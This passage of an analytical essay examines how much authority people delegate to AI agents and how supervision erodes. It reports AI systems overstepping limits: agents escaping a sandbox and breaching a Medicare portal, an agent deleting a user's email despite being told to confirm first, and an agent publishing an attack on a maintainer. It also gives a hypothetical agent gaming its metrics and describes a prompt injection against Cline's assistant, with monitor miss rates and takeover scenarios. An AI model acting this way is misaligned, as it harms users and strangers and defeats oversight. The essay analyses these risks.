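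Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, but the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for who had contributed the code, so it may reflect the developers more than AI. But developers who ran fleets of agents had less than 30% of their pull requests reviewed, down from about 50% in early 2024, before they had the agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the project got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from its core members.

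OpenAI reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully in the six months before September 2026 needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of that work needs no attention, but a researcher can't know which parts in advance unless the agents fail predictably.

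### Approving without reading

Each of a coding agent's permission prompts requires a small review, and people soon tire of them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users now watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or stuck, so the interruptions don't necessarily show that users were looking for harm.

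In other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks go wrong more often, which is a reason to check them more, but they also involve many more steps, so checking them takes more work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of sessions started with the prompts switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work and were asked once per session to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

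The rule explains why so many people switch the prompts off. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 25 cents, and a dangerous command would cost $500. If he catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompts pay for themselves only if more than about one command in 270 is dangerous. If he catches 5%, more than one in 100 must be dangerous. He would catch more if he read each prompt properly, but that would take longer than ten seconds.

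Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts, and its testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and user approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt had left out information they needed. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before an experiment. Only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

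Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may keep approving requests because they are tired.

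### Cheaper ways to check

Companies have options besides checking everything or nothing. Some reduce both the harm from errors and the cost of supervision, while others move the problem elsewhere.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from errors. If the company can restore the old version of its shop within minutes, a faulty change might cost $100 instead of $500. An agent that makes 5% errors then loses the company $5 per change without review, the same as the uncaught loss before, and the company saves the $15 it paid for review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though its own model made those judgements. But a company can undo a mistake only if somebody notices it, so it still has to watch for errors afterwards. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that permission prompts make it clearer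 whether an action can be undone.

Reviewing only high-stakes work also helps, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose one change in ten touches payments and would cost $4,100 if it went wrong, while the others would cost $100. The average is still $500. If the agent gets 2% of changes wrong, reviewing everything costs $17 per change and reviewing nothing costs $10. Reviewing only the payment changes costs about $5 per change on average, of which about $3.40 is loss from uncaught errors. Compared with no review, the company saves money and prevents more harm, provided that it can tell in advance which changes are dangerous.

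People also seem to pay more attention when the question is worth asking. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of them probably wanted a different approach, and a sensible plan doesn't guarantee that every step will be safe. Rules set in advance can also fail. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants' rules blocked fewer of the agent's oversteps than approving each action did, and a person had explicitly approved most of the oversteps that happened.

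Isolating an agent removes the need for many permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. The sandbox limits the loss from each error only if someone has set it up correctly, so people have to check the sandbox instead of the agent's commands. OpenAI's agents, for example, got onto the internet through the one service that their test environment left open to them.

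Automated checks save the most labour. If an AI reviewer costs 50 cents and catches the same 80% of errors as the employee, the company gets the same protection for $14.50 less. Only 1% of changes would still be faulty after that check, well below the 3.75% threshold at which it is worth paying the employee to look as well. The company would then drop the human check, leaving the errors that AI reviewers miss. If the reviewer and the agent are similar models, they may miss the same errors.

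Anthropic now uses an automated check by default for most individual subscribers and small teams. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It did slightly worse on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 such actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

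Sampling prevents few errors, but it lets the company check its estimate of the error rate. Deming called sampling incoming goods a waste of money, but his rule relies on the factory's existing record of its share of bad parts. A company that has stopped reviewing its agent no longer has such a record. If the agent makes errors in 2% of its changes, reviewing one in ten at random raises the cost per change from $10 to $10.70. The reviews give the company some chance of noticing when a new version of the model makes more mistakes.

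The sample has to be fairly large. The reviewer misses one error in five, so he would find something wrong in only 3% of the changes made by an agent exactly at the 3.75% threshold. The company would need about 100 clean reviews in a row, costing about $1,500, to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below the threshold. It would have to start again with each new model, and 100 reviews would probably not reveal the one fault in 1,000 that wipes the database.

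## Does usefulness push delegation ever further?

It is sensible for a company to stop reviewing an agent's work when the reviews cost more than they save. Other companies with similar costs will do the same, and they will have more reason to check less as models become more reliable. The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that although AI systems get their power from people, people will keep handing it over because it is profitable.

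### Why tools turn into agents

Karnofsky hoped AI could stay a tool that leaves the acting to people. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that such restraint wouldn't last.

Gwern's economic reason is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor would rather have the profit than a stock tip. A person who approves each step also slows the process down, and Gwern uses Amdahl's law to show how much. Under this law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

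Suppose an invoice takes an AI five minutes to process and a clerk five minutes to check. Removing the clerk makes the work twice as fast. If a better model then does its part in 30 seconds, checking takes five of the five and a half minutes, and removing the clerk makes the work 11 times as fast. She is as good at her job as before, but her employer now gains much more by doing without her.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to look at, run an experiment to test a guess, or spend longer on a hard question. It can also simply answer, as a tool does, so he argues that it should always do at least as well as a tool. He adds that this holds only if the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. An agent that deletes a live service to fix a small fault does much worse than a tool that only suggests the deletion.

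Gwern accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many copies failing together might slow or even stop the change, "but the pressure will always be there". He was right about the products, since AI companies now sell agents as well as chatbots. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation, that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. But selling agents doesn't determine how much authority buyers will give them. For example, the copy that sends the small company's emails is an agent even if it has to ask before sending each one.

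### Getting what can be measured

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slower way to lose control in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it is best at goals people can measure quickly. It's easier to measure whether a system persuaded a voter than whether it helped her work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

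Suppose the small company judges its complaints agent by how many complaints it closes. The agent finds that slow replies make some customers give up, which closes their complaints. The finance director notices and adds a satisfaction survey, and the agent learns to send the survey only to customers who got refunds. She fixes that too. Christiano expects that people will keep up with such problems for a while, but that the fixes will eventually become too complicated for people to design. They will then hand that job to AI as well, and that AI will also work towards something easy to measure.

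He thinks there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for a time, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the essay's second half, he adds that training might produce systems that seek influence and make themselves useful to get it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees", where almost everyone doing anything would oppose going back to the old arrangement.

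Bad targets are much older than AI, and Christiano himself says the early stages would look like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems. Organisations have survived bad targets because their staff could usually see when one had become silly. His prediction therefore depends on AI finding loopholes faster than people can understand them, which is more likely in a system with millions of agents than in one company's complaints department.

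### Selection without a decision

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that delegation can grow without anyone being persuaded. Natural selection works on anything that varies and competes, including AI systems, so the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs is behaving selfishly, whatever its motives.

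The speed of selection depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose companies with unsupervised agents do 1% of the business in some market and gain 10% a year on companies that supervise theirs. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 a year, so the groups are the same size after about 48 years. If the yearly gain is 50%, it takes about 11 years. No company has to change its policy for this to happen, because the companies that supervise their agents become a smaller part of the market.

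If accidents and lawsuits make the unsupervised companies grow more slowly than the others, their share shrinks by the same arithmetic. Selection therefore favours whatever makes companies grow faster, and the dispute is largely about whether giving up control will speed up growth, and by how much.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They ask why economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. A less visible reason, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, is that these institutions have always needed people's work.

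Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour about 60%. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work instead, they would lose that income unless governments arranged a replacement. States also have reasons to look after people who pay taxes and serve in the army. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

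Several pressures would push people to delegate more to AI. Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose ground to those that didn't, and an AI system can be copied, while a person takes years to train. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, so fewer people would be able to do the work and the need for AI would grow.

The government could tax AI companies and support everyone else, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to get even food or land. Either could happen without any AI system seeking power. The argument is close to the consent theory of power, except that people could no longer put pressure on the state by striking.

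### A total that nobody chose

These arguments rest on different assumptions. Gwern's would apply even to a monopolist, who also wants the job done without supervising it, whereas Hendrycks's requires competitors. Christiano's requires only a gap between what people want and what they can measure. But in all of them, each grant of authority can make sense to the person who makes it while nobody decides how much authority AI should have in total. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes people voluntarily granting AI systems more and more power "in a vicious cycle".

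Delegation can go wrong without anyone making a mistake. Suppose ten firms in a town hire their bookkeepers from the same group of people, who learned the job as junior clerks checking invoices. Each firm that gives the checking to an AI saves €10,000 a year. But fewer clerks then learn the trade, so each of the ten firms pays an extra €2,000 a year to find someone who can tell when the software is wrong. Switching therefore leaves a firm €8,000 a year better off than not switching, whatever the other nine do. If all ten switch, however, each saves €10,000 and pays an extra €20,000, so each is €10,000 a year worse off than if none had switched.

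All ten directors knowingly granted the authority, and each could take it back tomorrow, so this counts as delegation even in the strict sense. Yet all ten would vote against the result, and a director who reversed her own decision would lose €8,000. AI would have only the power people delegated to it in every firm in the town, but that would not protect the firms from this result.

### Does the market hold delegation back?

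Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their evidence, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for its caution, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. Tesla, also aggressive, was still in business and facing lawsuits, so only three companies fit the pattern so far.

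Waymo's success also supports the view that usefulness pushes delegation further. The company was the most careful about handing over the driving, and its cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The market punished premature delegation and rewarded delegation that worked, which makes the process slower and safer but stops it only if AI stops becoming more reliable. The calculations about when to review an agent's work lead to the same conclusion.

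Regulation is a stronger reply, because it can change what is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to cut safety have been common, such as those in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Companies raced because other people bore the harm, and they stopped when regulators made them pay for it. In the town with ten firms, charging each firm more than €8,000 a year for dropping its junior clerks would be enough to save the clerks' jobs.

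But someone would have to notice and measure the harm. Unlike a factory fire, a slow shortage of people who understand bookkeeping has no victims whom everybody can count. A country's rules also don't bind its rivals, as Christiano points out about states that slow down. Both problems are worse for the harms in *Gradual Disempowerment* than for accidents, where regulators have a good record.

Another reply is that automation creates new work for people in specifying what they want and supervising the result. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold and deal with paperwork. These tasks are much harder to automate than motorway driving. Gwern describes how the human role shrank in chess played by people and programs together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later,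 people picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception, and they are probably right that most jobs are more like trucking. But people may not provide more supervision just because more is needed. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the amount of work grew much faster than the number of reviewers.

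Some buyers will also pay for a person's judgement because it is a person's. A family may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis even if software explains it equally well. Kulveit and colleagues expect human artists to survive, but in niche markets. Such preferences protect some jobs but not much authority, because a hospital could keep its doctors for these conversations and let software decide how many beds to open.

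### The critics of gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, published rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* in August 2025. His main objection is that even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own the companies and the computers and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. So he expects economic power to concentrate among a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but a different one from everyone losing control.

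He also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were honest with them, because the systems would warn them and there are few enough leaders to agree on a remedy. He thinks scenarios in which AI does what its users intend and everyone loses power anyway are perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to AI could even be good for people if the AI served them better than they serve themselves.

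In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered the point about ownership with examples from history. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. These cases show that ownership doesn't guarantee influence. But the aristocrats lost ground to industrialists and the kings to parliaments, so other people gained what they lost, which is closer to Davidson's prediction than to Duvenaud's.

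Ownership gives less protection when the owner doesn't understand the business. Davidson says he could compete by letting his AI systems make as much money as possible with no oversight. He would then have an owner's formal authority but very little real authority. Christiano imagined investors in this position, surrounded by advisers who convince them that their money is having an effect. Davidson's argument therefore depends on the systems being trustworthy, as he acknowledges.

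When he tried to build the best case for the theory, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that flatter users and play down long-term risks, because users prefer them. People who insist on the truth use less AI and control a shrinking share of wealth. This can happen without any AI seeking power or anyone plotting it, because companies are giving customers what they ask for.

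Davidson adds that slow problems leave time to respond, with better evidence than anyone has now. Jan Kulveit had already criticised a related habit in a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. According to the discussion below the post, people who study one part of society tend to assume that a less familiar part will solve the problem. For example, an economist might expect the state to redistribute income, and a political scientist might expect workers to use their economic weight to hold the state to account. Both answers fail together, because each relies on an institution that the same change weakens.

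One reader of the post asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to production, and another answered that those who do contribute care about them. That suggests a society could keep looking after people it doesn't need, at least while somebody who cares about them has influence. Other readers wanted detailed accounts of how a particular country would get from its current situation to the predicted one, which Davidson also found missing.

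In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes things worse. Their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though people who feel threatened by a technology usually organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through.

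This is somewhat unfair to Christiano, who expected populist pushes for reform, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. But they all predict that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that they give it too little attention. Resistance has already had effects, such as the Australian government's promise of new rules after the Medicare breach. However, that backlash followed a break-in, and nobody has yet shown that people react as strongly to many small grants of authority that work well.

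### What the figures measure

Most statistics on AI count how many people or companies use it and give little information about what they let it decide. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. A firm where one clerk asks a chatbot about grammar counts the same as a firm whose AI agent pays the suppliers.

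Such figures can mislead even as measures of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study is two years old, and use has certainly grown, but it is still worth checking whether people rely on a tool or have only tried it.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) comes a little closer to measuring authority because it covers agents. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This fits poorly with the view that organisations extend trust only as AI earns it, since many are expanding before they can point to a gain, though they may be copying competitors or expecting the profit later. It also fits poorly with the selection argument,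 because agents that add nothing to profit give the companies using them no advantage. The figures also don't show how much authority the agents have, since a company can scale up agents that need permission for everything they do.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude, separates collaborative use from directive use, in which a person hands over a whole task with little discussion. Directive use rose from 27% of conversations around the start of 2025 to 39% that August, but by November collaborative use was again ahead of automated use, which includes directive use. The index covers only Anthropic's users, and it measures delegation of tasks. Someone who delegates the writing of an essay can still decide not to use it.

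In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and although "leads" suggests real authority over how the work goes, people supervise it. An AI developer is also better placed than almost any other employer to hand work to AI, so the figure shows how fast delegation can grow in the most favorable conditions.

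Evidence about approvals comes closest to measuring authority. Experienced users of Claude Code turn off its approval prompts more often than beginners do, and people at the company in He and colleagues' study review a smaller share of changes than they used to. Both findings are about programmers, who can usually undo a mistake, so the findings are a poor guide to hospitals or courts.

### A plateau or a ratchet

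A rising trend can't show whether delegation will level off, because early growth looks the same whether it later stops at half the work or never stops. Moments when conditions change would give better evidence.

If delegation is heading for a plateau, we would expect companies to stop widening their agents' authority at some point, even as better models arrive. They would reserve some decisions for people, such as borrowing money or dismissing staff, and keep hiring people who could make those decisions well. After an accident, they would reduce their agents' authority until somebody had fixed the cause. Companies that supervised their agents closely would keep their market share.

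If delegation is a ratchet, the limits on what AI may do would loosen with each new model and hardly ever tighten. A company might tighten its rules after an accident, then quietly loosen them within a few months. The people who used to do the work would leave, and nobody would replace them. Careful companies would lose business even when their competitors had more accidents.

Any company can keep such a record for itself. The small company's director could note each month how much its banking copy may pay without approval, and count how often she raised or lowered the limit. If she raised it eight times in two years and lowered it once, after an error she had since forgotten, she would have reason to worry even if every increase had been justified.

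Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, across whole economies, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. These would be much better measures than the share of firms using AI, though officials would have to define a major decision and companies would have to report how much their managers checked. The evidence so far is mixed. Amazon required more human review after the failure involving its coding agent, while Anthropic replaced most of its coding agent's permission prompts with an automated check.

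## Does the least cautious user set the level of risk?

Many of the people who gave AI agents wide powers in 2026 connected them to their own email and files, often on a home computer. Unlike Amazon and Anthropic, they had no security team, no lawyers and no customers to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to extend trust slowly, but that matters less if one careless user can harm everyone else, because the people who trust AI soonest will then determine how much harm there is.

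### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 100 firms each consider letting an AI agent publish software updates that nobody has reviewed. It is a bad idea, but each firm has a 3% chance of judging it acceptable. The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one does it is about 95%. With ten firms, that chance is 26%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of *n* people can carry out a harmful initiative alone, and each has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

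| Chance that each firm misjudges | 10 firms | 100 firms | 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. People overestimate the initiative's value as often as they underestimate it, so the average opinion of a large group is usually about right. But the most optimistic member decides what happens, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member tends to be. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm, had a dozen or two shipped over, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

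The arithmetic assumes that the firms judge independently. If all 100 follow the same consultant, the chance that any of them makes the mistake falls to 3%, but if one does, they all do. It also assumes that one firm can cause the harm alone. If each firm could hurt only itself, only about three of the 100 would suffer.

Real firms are also less public-spirited than the people in the model, who all want what is best for everyone. A firm that ignores its customers' losses may grant the permission even after judging the risks correctly, so the real chance could be higher than the formula gives.

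Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share information, hold a vote or defer to existing rules. A firm that can't do any of these can still ask whether it is likely to be right if it is the only one of 100 that thinks the idea is safe. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, somebody deciding alone should act whenever her estimate of the value is above zero, but if four people could act, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that the curse isn't a flaw in all collective action, since rational people allow for it. Firms that buy software rarely reason this way, and most don't know how many others are considering granting the same permission.

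*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that society has gained a lot from people who acted without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Early users of a new technology can also help everyone by discovering what goes wrong. That is a good reason to let people experiment, as long as the experimenters bear most of the harm.

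### One agent, many rules

OpenClaw, briefly called Moltbot, is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, uses a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, and that it is designed to act without waiting for a prompt.

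According to *Agents Unleashed*, the project attracted two million visitors within a few days of a post on a technology news site in late January, and reportedly had millions of installations. Some careful hobbyists bought a separate computer for it, and Mac Minis sold out. But James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, thought far too many people were installing it on their personal devices with no isolation.

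Some OpenClaw users didn't know how much they were delegating. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that badly set permissions could give the agent more authority than its users realised. Much of the risk comes from "skills", add-ons that let it open files or run commands, because the agent decides when to use them. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't understand how to run a command line.

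Governments and large companies were much stricter. In March 2026, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. According to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, some staff weren't allowed to install it even on personal phones that used the company network, while other notices required only prior approval. Officials advised users to grant it minimum permissions and avoid administrator accounts.

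Even within China, policies conflicted. Several local governments offered subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000. Tencent and other technology companies released versions that were easy to install. Kendra Schaefer, who analyzes Chinese technology policy, said that regulators there usually respond very fast but that people were adopting agents even faster.

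American banks set their own limits on AI agents in October, according to *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026). The details here come from InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Gizmodo article. JPMorgan Chase refuses to let outside agents into its systems on behalf of retail customers. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks attempts to use Meta's agent, Muse, for transactions. Schwab plans to let outside models view balances through MCP but not move money, and its own assistant, Charley, won't trade.

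There is less evidence about firms of different sizes. Small businesses and freelancers have used OpenClaw to find sales prospects and update customer records, and one security firm described users running entire companies through it. At ExxonMobil, reviewers decide how much autonomy each agent may have. A freelancer has no reviewers, so she probably relies on the software's default settings.

Those settings vary too, as with the checkout approvals in ChatGPT Agent and Comet. OpenClaw's second major version, released in August, included a sandbox for untrusted code, but users had to switch it on.

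### Does carelessness punish the careless?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies stop competing by cutting safety once regulation makes them pay for their accidents, and that Waymo benefited from its caution in self-driving cars. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that regulators did fairly little in that case but could always threaten to revoke a company's licence.

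They are less worried about races between countries because they expect accidents to happen mainly in the country that regulates badly. They compare AI accidents with accidents in nuclear power, which never had an equivalent of the nuclear arms race. Because the danger was local, the public in many countries turned against nuclear power and held the industry back.

Narayanan and Kapoor's counter-example is social media. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much to limit the harm. They give two reasons why transport is different. A car crash is easy to blame on a company, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media does to people. Society has also had more than a century to settle who is responsible for safe transport, and in the early decades of the car nobody expected it to be the manufacturers.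 They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

OpenClaw's first year looks more like social media. Its risks were well known by February, when OpenAI hired Steinberger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus that month, but by May the company was testing a product based on it. The market could still punish an aggressive product, and some competitors already sell better isolation. But regulators can't stop people from running OpenClaw by revoking a licence, because nobody needs one.

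An incident in the past year also counts against the argument about countries. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal harmed a government that had no part in supervising it. The break-in happened during OpenAI's own development work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about accidents when people adopt AI. Still, software connected to the internet can harm people in other countries much more easily than a power station can.

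### Harm that stays with the user

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, Krebs on Security reports. Her job was AI safety, so even people who know the risks can be careless.

Yue lost her own messages, and how careful other people are doesn't affect the safety of her inbox. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest in cases like this, because users have every reason to learn from such losses, and other people can learn from them without losing anything.

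A user may still know too little about the risk to avoid it, which is a good reason to protect her with warnings and safer defaults. But her lack of knowledge doesn't mean that her choices endanger anyone else.

### Harm to people who delegated nothing

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library that people download about 130 million times a month, as a volunteer. The project requires a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. In February, he rejected a submission from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an angry article attacking him, according to Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and later apologised.

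Shambaugh's cautious rule kept the code out of his project, but it couldn't protect his reputation from an agent that somebody else had allowed to publish. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, the agent's operator didn't order the article or read it in advance, and left the agent running for six days afterwards.

This case probably shows little about the typical agent. If a million people ran OpenClaw and only one agent in 100,000 ever attacked a stranger, we would still expect about ten attacks, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%. But strangers bear the harm even if the rate is low, and the users whose agents cause it have little reason to change.

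A law that made operators pay for harm their agents cause would give them a reason to be careful, if victims could find them. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* suggests that if agents began writing for the magazine or taking actuarial exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline their creators. Open-source projects accept work from strangers, whom they can't discipline in the same way.

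Other people's information is also at risk. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control pages were open to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, anyone who got in could read months of private messages, including messages from friends and customers who had never installed an agent.

If each careless user hurts one or two strangers, the total harm of this kind depends on how many careless users there are, not on the single least cautious one. But someone like Shambaugh can't reduce that total much by being careful himself.

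Gatekeepers can reduce this risk. Suppose each of 100 bank customers has a 3% chance of letting an agent attempt a fraudulent transfer that a stranger has planted. If the bank independently stops 99% of these attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 95% to about 3%, because a transfer must now get past both the customer and the bank.

Schwab's limits work this way, though nobody knows how many attempts they miss. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking dozens of attempts by AI agents a week, which he took as a sign that people aren't yet ready to trust AI with their money. His figure includes only the agents Schwab recognised, and some browser agents look like an ordinary person using Chrome. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* also describes agents that got into customer accounts or tried to make transactions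 against bank policy.

### Harm that spreads

The curse applies most fully where one mistake can reach everyone. Cline, which makes a coding tool, used an automated assistant, and in January an attacker planted an instruction where the assistant would read it. The attacker then exploited other weaknesses to publish a tampered version of the tool as an official update. Krebs on Security reports that this installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

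Cline's customers had trusted Cline, which had trusted its assistant. None of the thousands of customers had decided to run OpenClaw. Their exposure depended on Cline's judgement instead of their own, so the most cautious of them was as exposed as the least cautious.

Shared defaults have a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the file that shapes an OpenClaw agent's personality starts with a standard text that includes the words "You are becoming someone" and invites the agent to keep updating it. Shambaugh thinks it possible that the agent read his rejection as an attack on its identity. If he is right, every user who left that text alone ran the same risk. The risk then depends less on the most careless user than on the person who wrote the default, and improving the default reduces it for all of them.

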